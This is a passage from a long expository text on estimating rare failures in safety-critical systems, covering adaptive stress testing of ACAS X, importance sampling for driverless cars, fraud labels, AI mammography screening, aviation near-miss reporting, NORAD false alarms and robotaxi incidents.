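Random simulation is a slow way to find out why a system fails. At 3.6 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, engineers have to simulate about 2,800 encounters to see one. Lee and colleagues, who belonged to the ACAS X validation team, used adaptive stress testing to look for failures directly. It searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Among all sequences *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ that end in a near-collision, it tries to find the one with the highest

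log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ),

where each *x* is something random that happens at one moment, such as a pilot starting a turn, and *p* is its probability in the situation at that moment. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. This term keeps the search from returning useless answers. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from being told so.

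The search method resembles the one in many game-playing programs. It tries a sequence of maneuvers, scores it by how close the aircraft came to each other and how probable the maneuvers were, and then tries more variations of the sequences that scored well. It needs no information about how ACAS X works internally. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the method controls the aircraft only indirectly, by picking the seeds, the numbers that determine what a simulator's random number generators produce.

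Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each from a different starting position, and 18 found a near-collision. With three aircraft, 25 out of 100 did. These percentages don't measure how often ACAS X fails, because each search tries many variations and keeps the worst. Searches that found no near-collision don't prove that their starting positions were safe, since the method can miss failures.

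The individual cases are more informative than the counts. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, and one pilot then began climbing as instructed just after ending up below the other aircraft. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system instructed all the pilots to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation as they got closer horizontally. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and its messages can conflict when three aircraft are involved.

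The researchers also developed a version that runs an old and a new system side by side and searches for encounters in which only the new one fails. This is useful for testing software updates, which can introduce new failures even while reducing the total number.

### Importance sampling

To find failures quickly and still get a failure rate, engineers can use importance sampling. They draw dangerous situations more often than these really occur, then give each failure less weight to make up for it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real operation and *q*(*x*) the probability with which the engineers draw it. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

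(1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *F* is 1 if the system failed in that run and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and a car crashes in 1 percent of the tight ones and in none of the others. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000 cut-ins. With random sampling, engineers would need about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes. If they make half of all runs tight instead, 10,000 runs will include about 5,000 tight cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which matches the true rate of one in 100,000 and requires 500 times fewer runs.

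The estimate is only as accurate as *p*. If one cut-in in 100 is actually tight, each crash should count ten times as much and the true rate is one in 10,000, even though the simulated runs are the same.

The method also fails if *q* is zero for a situation that can cause a crash. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is a trailer that has come loose, and the car hits half of these trailers, but the simulator doesn't include them. Loose trailers would cause five times as many crashes as the tight cut-ins, but the estimate would still be one in 100,000 and would look just as precise as before.

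### The curse of rarity

Real traffic involves a long series of choices, and the weight of a run is the product of their *p*/*q* ratios. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but after 20 choices the weights range from about one in a million to more than 3,000, so a few runs can dominate the result. The number of runs that engineers need grows roughly with the average squared weight, which is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, after 20 choices and about 5 billion after 100.

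The curse of rarity, Liu and Feng's name for the shortage of useful data on dangerous events, is therefore more severe when those events depend on many variables. In the 2024 published version of their paper, they argue that a single kind of danger can be just as hard to learn about as a "long tail" of many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together cause many failures. They therefore consider the usual focus on the long tail mistaken. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer failures to learn from.

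An older method, importance splitting, leaves the probabilities as they are. The simulator runs ordinary traffic until two cars come within, say, 20 meters of each other, then makes many copies of that moment and lets each continue separately. If one run in 100 gets that far, one copy in 100 then gets within 5 meters, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is one in a million. Engineers can estimate each of the three probabilities with a few thousand runs. As Liu and Feng point out, good intermediate steps are hard to choose for a complicated problem, and some failures happen without warning signs.

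Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, made importance sampling work in longer stretches of traffic. In their simulator, the surrounding cars nearly always behave as in recorded traffic, but at a few critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest danger makes a hostile maneuver. At all other moments *p* and *q* are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the weights stay manageable.

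The network had to learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. Here the score penalizes crashes with large weights, because those make the estimate unstable. Ordinary training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments in three steps:

1. Estimate at each moment whether a crash could happen soon, for instance within the next second.
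2. Delete the moments when it couldn't, and the whole run if there is nothing left.
3. Join up the remaining moments, so that the outcome of the run is credited directly to the decisions that mattered.

In one experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to the automated car and was trained to make it crash. The editing removed 80.5 percent of the runs and 99.3 percent of all moments. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but it got stuck from the start when trained on the full data.

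The researchers then measured how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 percent.

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane highway, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| 25 km of three-lane highway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
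| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two test tracks, a real Lincoln with open-source driving software drove among virtual cars that a simulator added to its view of the road, so it could crash into them repeatedly without damage. The figure of 25 million ordinary tests was calculated from the crash rate, and those tests were not driven. An estimate this precise requires about 30 crashes, however rare crashes are.

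For the 400-meter highway, Feng and colleagues checked their method against ordinary simulation. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million for ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. This is good evidence that the method works as intended, but the 234 million ordinary runs produced only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a modest error.

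The track results are less certain. An estimate from 156 runs can look precise because none of the runs included an important kind of crash that carries a large weight. The simulator also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the crash rates don't account for weather or other factors.

### Simulated failures and real ones

The speed-ups are relative to simulated traffic, and the crash rates also come from a simulator. Feng and colleagues argue that their ordinary traffic represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving. That is plausible for everyday behavior but less so for crashes, because such recordings contain very few of them. Liu and Feng themselves warn that an inaccurate simulation can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The video generators that removed most real crashes would make it look safer.

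The developers of ACAS X already knew about the problem with pairwise messages when Lee and colleagues showed them the three-aircraft failures. The search had therefore found a real flaw without using any information about the design. But in other failures, one aircraft suddenly dived or climbed toward another just as they were about to pass. The researchers believe these are even rarer in reality than the model predicts, because the simulator left out the alerts about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before it tells them to maneuver.

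In the simulator, ACAS X also had perfect sensors and pilots always followed its instructions after a fixed delay, so no search could have found a failure caused by a noisy sensor or a pilot who ignored an instruction. A simulation can therefore exaggerate some failures and hide others, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Regulators now ask manufacturers to deal with this openly. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that under the new UN rules, virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria and companies must keep monitoring their cars after deployment. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits. These requirements are reasonable, but they set no minimum share of simulated failures that must turn out to be real. The best way to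 check whether the failures are real is to look for similar cases in real records or to stage some of the failures on a track.

### Searching for missed launches

Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator and a definition of failure. Failure is easy to define for the Space Force's filter, which fails when it discards a real launch. A search could vary the missile's burn time and heading, the clouds and the angle of the sun until the filter discards a simulated launch, favoring combinations that look plausible based on recorded launches. Engineers could then look through the archives for real launches in similar conditions and check whether the filter keeps them.

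The side-by-side version would suit new processing software like the package the Space Force accepted in September 2025. Engineers could search for launches that the old software reports but the new software misses. They would want to fix such a fault even if they couldn't say how often it would matter.

The Space Force also has data for building something like an encounter model for launch detection. With 6,500 potential events a month, it can measure how often most kinds of false track occur, and its recorded launches give a rougher picture of ordinary launches. Importance sampling might then let it estimate a much lower miss rate than the filter's trial could demonstrate with its 83 or so launches. The curse of rarity is also milder here than in driving. Liu and Feng write that rebalancing methods usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, and the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 to 1 is only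 slightly higher. They write that the ratios in safety-critical driving tasks often exceed a million to one.

The exposure distribution *p* changes in a war, but engineers can reuse the old simulations because *p* appears only in the weights. They can recalculate the miss rate for a month with ten times as many salvos without running anything again, provided they have already simulated enough salvos. The largest simulated salvos remain hard to check against real ones.

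### Nuclear attacks without an exposure distribution

Engineers could also search for failures in a program that assesses attacks. They could search through simulated nuclear attacks for one that the program dismisses as harmless, and through harmless situations for one that it reports as an attack. The second search might find the kind of coincidence in Saltini's story, where a submarine drill happened during strange atmospheric conditions. The realism of any failure they found would still depend on the simulator. Such searches would be a good use for the synthetic data that the Defense Innovation Unit wants from its bidders.

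But nobody can turn these failures into a rate at which the program would miss real nuclear attacks, because *p* is unknown. Suppose the program misses one in 1,000 simulated attacks that begin with a large salvo and one in five that begin with a few missiles from submarines. If an analyst assumes that 1 percent of nuclear attacks would begin with the submarine missiles, the overall miss rate is 0.3 percent. If the analyst instead assumes half, the rate is 10 percent. There are no attacks on record to show which estimate is closer. It isn't even clear that *p* is a stable frequency, since an attacker can choose the scenario.

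The engineers can avoid this problem by reporting the worst result for any kind of attack on the list, here 20 percent. This requires no exposure distribution and shows them what to work on first. But the figure depends on how finely they divide the list. If they split the submarine attacks into narrower groups, they may well find one that the program always misses.

The rate of false alarms is easier to estimate, at least in peacetime. The Space Force knows roughly how often harmless launches of each kind take place, so it could use importance sampling to estimate how often the program would mistake one for a nuclear attack. It can't do this with any confidence for a crisis, because there are too few crises on record to estimate *p*.

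A catalogue of attack scenarios has the same weakness as the simulator without loose trailers. Planners could list the number of missiles, the launch sites, the targets and which sensors fail first, and then test every combination, say 1,000 of them. Passing them all would show only that the program handles the planners' ideas about how a nuclear war would begin, and dividing the same ranges more finely to get 10,000 scenarios wouldn't add a new idea. The EU regulation calls for carmakers to go beyond observed values in critical scenarios, but also to provide evidence from real accidents and driving behavior, whereas no values have been observed for a nuclear attack.

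The UN rules address gaps in driving test scenarios partly by monitoring cars on the road, where unlisted situations eventually appear and can be added to the next round of tests. Monitoring launches can fill gaps in the same way. For attack assessment, however, monitoring can add only harmless launches and conventional strikes to the catalogue unless a nuclear attack occurs. Attack assessment also lacks a human benchmark, because no officer has ever had to recognize a real nuclear attack.

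This matters when engineers decide what to do about a failure they have found. Lee and colleagues explain that the designers of ACAS X could have made it intervene earlier in the sudden dives, but pilots everywhere would then get more alerts, and such dives are extremely rare. The designers of an attack assessment program would face a similar choice whenever a search turned up a missed attack. They could make the program more sensitive and count the extra false alarms it raised on recorded launches. But if they left the program unchanged, they would have no data to show that such an attack was too unlikely to worry about.

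## Finding out whether an alarm was right

To measure how often a system misses real events, someone has to find the events that set off no alarm. This requires ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of what happened in each case, gained afterwards. Banks, hospitals and airlines all have ways of getting it, but it often arrives late and is usually worst for the cases the system let through.

### Payments that nobody checked

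*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a card company learns which payments were fraudulent. Simple rules block the most obviously suspicious requests, and a model scores the payments that go through. Investigators phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards and label their recent payments as genuine or fraudulent. Other customers notice a fraud themselves and dispute it, but the chargeback that reverses the payment may come weeks later. If nobody complains within about a month, the company counts the payment as genuine.

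Investigators' labels are selective, because they check a payment only if the model gave it or another payment on the same card a high score. Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Investigators find 40 of the frauds, customers later report 130, and nobody notices the other 30. On the day of the payments, the company knows of 40 frauds and flagged all of them, so its sensitivity looks like 100 percent. After the customers' reports, it looks like 40 out of 170, or 24 percent. The real figure is 20 percent, and the 30 unnoticed frauds go into the training data as honest payments.

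When a company blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. A thief won't complain, and an honest customer may use another card instead of complaining.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how to train a model on such labels, using more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2 percent of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. The usual approach pools all the labels, which leaves the few from investigators heavily outnumbered. They instead trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the late ones, then averaged the two scores, which made the daily alerts more precise. Choosing the best possible weights for each day in hindsight hardly improved on a plain average.

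The two sets of labels describe very different payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that if half the alerts are correct, half the payments in the investigators' set are frauds. A model trained only on that set was good at picking out the most suspicious cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. The late labels cover nearly all payments, but thieves may have changed their methods by the time the labels arrive. When the researchers joined payments from two separate months to imitate a sudden change, precision fell by 12.5 percent for the model with late labels only and by 7.7 percent for the combination.

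A standard statistical correction for selective labels, similar to importance sampling, gives each checked case more weight the less likely it was to be checked. The correction worked when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues drew the labeled payments at random from those above €500. It made the alerts worse when the labels came from investigators, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked and so got the least weight.

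Random checks would solve this, but the researchers rule them out because each one would replace a check on a suspicious card. At a fraud rate of 0.2 percent, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days. The researchers also had to score the models on records that count unreported frauds as genuine, so the experiments can't show whether the models caught those frauds.

### Cancers found between screenings

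Breast cancer screening has the same problem, because doctors do biopsies mainly on women whose mammograms look suspicious. If a woman gets a normal result but develops symptoms and is diagnosed before her next screening, her cancer is called an interval cancer. Researchers can use a cancer register to trace it back to the earlier mammogram. Screening programs can therefore count many of their misses, but only after about two years.

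A Swedish trial called MASAI used interval cancers to test AI. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. The researchers published the final results in *The Lancet* in early 2026.

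| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20 percent, so AI support narrowly passed. It also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. This is strong evidence that a program can take over part of the work without missing many more cancers, at least with this program and these radiologists.

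The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the extra 65 are probably cancers that would otherwise have turned up at a later screening, and some may never have caused any harm. Finding them raises the sensitivity figure, even though they would not have counted as misses without AI. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, 82 of them missed, its sensitivity would have been 77 percent.

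Screening finds the disease in about one woman in 200, yet collecting 175 missed cases required following over 100,000 women for two years.

### Crashes that almost happened

Airlines know when a crash has occurred, but they have to find out why. They can't learn everything they need from so few crashes, so they also record precursors, which are events that could have led to a crash but didn't.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the best-known American system for reporting near misses, grew out of a 1974 crash. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The reporting system began in 1976 so that airlines would share such warnings. Pilots,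 controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Voluntary reports explain how something went wrong, but they can't show how often it happens, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Flight data can show this, because many airlines download the recorders after ordinary flights and count precursors to accidents, such as landings that began too fast or too high. The airlines then know both the number of precursors and the number of flights.

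After a crash, an independent body investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA and often criticizes it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These records existed before the crash, but nobody had acted on them. Collecting records of close calls prevents crashes only if somebody looks for patterns in them and has the authority to make changes.

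Precursors can also help estimate a crash rate, which equals the rate of precursors multiplied by the share that end in a crash. Aviation has enough precursors and crashes to check that share for many kinds of accident.

### Finding missed launches

Launch detection can borrow from all three fields. If the Space Force's filter hides the tracks it judges to be false, operators will never label them, so those tracks are like blocked payments. Random checks would help little. The filter would discard about 5,200 tracks a month, and if one of them each month were a real launch, checking 1 percent at random would find one about every eight years.

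A better method is to start from known events, as is done for interval cancers. Space agencies announce many launches, radars pick up others, and in a war people on the ground report where missiles landed. Engineers could compare a list of these launches with the tracks the filter discarded and count the misses. They could also run two programs on the same recording, so they wouldn't need to divide the launches into two groups as the MASAI trial divided women. The list would be least complete for short-range or secret launches, which may also be the hardest to detect.

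### American false alarms from 1977 to 1980

An alarm of nuclear attack can be labeled true or false within about half an hour, or ten minutes for missiles launched from a submarine, because by then any missiles would have arrived. Officers usually dismiss a false alarm sooner.

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, reproduces NORAD's counts of the conferences that Barrett and colleagues described. The counts for 1977 to 1983 total 999 first conferences about possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. None of these events was an attack, so those seven years alone provide about a thousand labeled negatives and no positives.

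Declassified memos show how officers reached some of these verdicts. William Odom, a White House military assistant, joined several of the calls. In June 1978 a radar in North Dakota indicated an attack, and NORAD traced the signal to a computer mistake within seven minutes. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, notes that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because satellites and radars earlier in the warning sequence should have detected real missiles first.

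A more convincing alarm came at four in the morning on October 3, 1979, when an old radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. The duty officer in the Pentagon considered a call that would have brought in the secretary of defense. He didn't make it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

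Everyone soon knew that the alarm was false, but the cause was much harder to establish. Two days later, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that there was no sign of a malfunction, that Soviet space debris falling out of orbit looked less and less likely as the cause, and that the cause might never be known. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, listed the cause as a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also attributes the alarm to a space object. The senators may have had better evidence by then, but they don't explain what resolved Odom's doubts. An engineer could safely label this case "no attack", but should be less sure about labeling the cause "space debris".

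In March 1980 sensors correctly detected missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, writes that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then the bomber force had changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to taxi. This case is a true positive for launch detection but a false alarm for attack assessment, so a data set with a single "false alarm" column would record one of the two incorrectly.

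### The faulty chip

The alarm of June 3, 1980 didn't come from a sensor. At 2:26 a.m., screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that officers realized within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers.

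NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers saw nothing wrong. On June 6 engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

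In response to the investigation, NORAD changed the format of its test message, installed a display of outgoing messages and added programs to check that each message matched the original data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. But the diagnosis of a faulty chip was not entirely certain. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the defense secretary told President Carter in July that NORAD hadn't been able to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

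There had also been a smaller false alert on May 28, six days before the first big one. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false information caused by computers or communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. Without records, NORAD had trouble learning from these errors, as an airline would if it kept no records of engine faults.

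### What the false alarms can't teach

These cases are useful for reducing false alarms if people distinguish between their causes. Marsh treats the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms that occur independently, about once a year. She calculates that two of them would overlap long enough to cause an accidental launch only about once in 19,000 years. But a real launch, like those near the Kuril Islands, can appear on satellites and radars together without any coincidence. She also writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in all six cases, which is wrong for the Kuril launches and for Mount Hebo.

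Even the counts are doubtful. Odom called the June 1978 conference the third of that year, but NORAD's table lists only two for the whole year. The alarm of June 6, 1980 isn't counted among the threat assessment conferences, although bomber crews started their engines.

None of this measures sensitivity to a nuclear attack. A missed attack, unlike a missed fraud, would be noticed, so the record has no misses only because there have been no attacks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who quickly dismissed the random numbers would have recognized a real attack that began with similar stray data, which can't be determined from the record. The rules that worked well in June 1980, such as distrusting a pattern that makes no sense, could also lead people to dismiss an unusual attack.

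The false alarms don't give a rate of accidental war either. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but doesn't estimate how close each came because experts disagree. Some think many came quite close, while others think none has since 1945. Aviation analysts can settle such disagreements by counting how many dangerous incidents ended in crashes. No false alarm has led to nuclear war, so the share that would is unknown and could be zero.

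Secrecy makes the few available cases harder to learn from. The public didn't know about the alert of May 28 until the National Security Archive published documents on it in 2012. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), also from the Archive, describes a 1976 US-Soviet agreement on urgent nuclear messages that apparently stayed secret until 2013. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the training-tape alarm of November 1979, Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Each side had reason to hide the weaknesses of its sensors, even though it depended on the other's system not to fail. United and TWA were in a similar position in 1974, with far less at stake.

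### Fail-safe reviews

In July 1980 one of Carter's advisers proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war. Odom argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980). He fairly pointed out that the Pentagon had already done a large study and briefed Congress. But he also warned that a new one would expose weaknesses in command and communications, leading to "debates we cannot win". An independent investigator exists partly so that people with this worry don't decide what gets investigated.

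In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, calls on every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews with AI in mind. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that people can test them adequately and that human judgment is central, but Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

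Like an accident investigation, such a review is independent, but it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. It would have suited the problems of 1980 well. Outside reviewers might have asked why a test message looked like an attack warning, or why nobody recorded equipment errors. But they would have no missed attack to examine, and their findings would probably be mostly secret, whereas the NTSB publishes its reports so that every airline can use them.

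Reviewers could still insist on better records than NORAD had. For every alarm, including those dismissed at the first step, a warning center could save the sensor data, the exact version of the software, its output and what the operator saw. Engineers could then reproduce an error by rerunning the program on the same data, which NORAD couldn't do with its chip. Governments could also share some causes of false alarms without revealing what their sensors can see, much as NASA removes pilots' names from incident reports. For example, sharing the advice never to send a test message in the format of an attack warning would reveal nothing about any radar, and the advice would have been useful in Moscow too.

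## Situations nobody prepared for

Good records can stop a known fault from setting off a second alarm, but the next alarm may have a cause that nobody has recorded. Makers of driverless cars constantly face this problem because many different rare situations occur on the road.

### How rare situations add up

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation on the road, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer on horseback, and each occurs once in 100 million miles on average. A company trains its car on 10 million miles of driving, in which each kind occurs 0.1 times on average. The chance that a particular kind is missing from the data is *e*^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, so the data will include about 950 kinds and lack the other 9,050.

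Most drivers will never meet any particular kind of situation missing from the car's training data, but together these situations occur about 90 times per million miles. If the car mishandles one in ten of them, it will fail about nine times per million miles. If it also fails once per million miles in familiar situations, nine in ten of its failures come from situations absent from its training data.

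More data helps slowly. With ten times as much, about 3,700 kinds of situation would still be missing from the data, and they would cause almost four failures per million miles. Real situations also differ in how rare they are, and the rarest take longest to turn up.

Engineers can't list what they haven't seen, but they can estimate how often they will meet something new. A formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind at roughly

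*N*₁/*N*,

where *N* is the number of unusual events in the data and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The imaginary company has about 1,000 unusual events on file, and about 905 kinds appear once, so the formula gives the right answer of about 90 percent. The Space Force could do the same with its false tracks if it recorded their causes. For nuclear attacks, both numbers are zero and the formula gives 0/0.

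### The pedestrian in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car had plenty of time to stop, since its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). At the impact speed of 39 mph, a car travels almost 100 meters in that time, and with good brakes it can stop in about 25. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "car," "bicycle" and "other." *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system reset its tracking at every switch.

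That reset discarded her earlier positions. A program needs at least two positions of the same object to work out its speed and direction. If it keeps starting over, it treats one person as a series of new objects, each with no recorded movement. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about seven meters in five seconds, enough to cross two lanes. Liu and Feng point out that a run of misclassifications can be dangerous, even though misclassifying an object in a single camera frame may do no harm.

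Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second, so that it wouldn't react violently to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that this "action suppression" started just before the crash. At 39 mph, a car travels 17 meters in one second. The operator was supposed to take over, but she had been looking down toward her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

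People cross streets away from crosswalks every day. Herzberg was an unfamiliar case only because the system's design, according to investigators quoted in Fortune, "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The changing labels were a sign that the system couldn't reliably identify what was ahead, but its designers hadn't programmed it to respond to that. They could have written a rule to slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing without needing any examples of jaywalkers.

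Uber later put a second operator back in each test car, improved its tracking of pedestrians and cyclists, and enabled automatic emergency stops, according to Short (2019).

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet (OccupySF, *‘Stuck and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*) while she was trapped underneath.

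Cruise explained the second movement in the recall notice it filed that November. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic, as it was designed to do after one. That maneuver is sensible after a minor scrape, but here it caused much of the damage. Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash. General Motors left the robotaxi business a year later.

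### Waymo's blackout, school buses and closed lanes

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a junction with broken traffic lights as a four-way stop. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited until someone answered.

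Waymo (2026) told California regulators that it had 829 cars in the affected area. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above the normal number, and an hour later the company suspended the service. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as the traffic jams. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

Robotaxis had encountered dark traffic lights before, but hundreds of cars had not sent requests about them at the same time. Suppose a remote team can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one waits three minutes. In some places robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS, a law school research center, suggests that this is hard to untangle if a company treats each car as independent.

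The stopped cars caused harm. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo agreed with city officials at a later hearing that first responders too often have to move disabled cars. Waymo has since set up an alert for surges in requests. It can also notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out," as a manager says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should work in the next blackout, but it may work less well in an earthquake that also brings down the phone network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that frozen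 cars could then be a serious obstacle.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Waymo's first remedy, a software update to more than 3,000 cars, wasn't enough. Most of the incidents that federal regulators are now examining came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

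In one of the later cases, on January 12, 2026, an automated car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No one was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car's system had flagged the case as uncertain, but referring such a case to a person prevents an error only if the person answers correctly.

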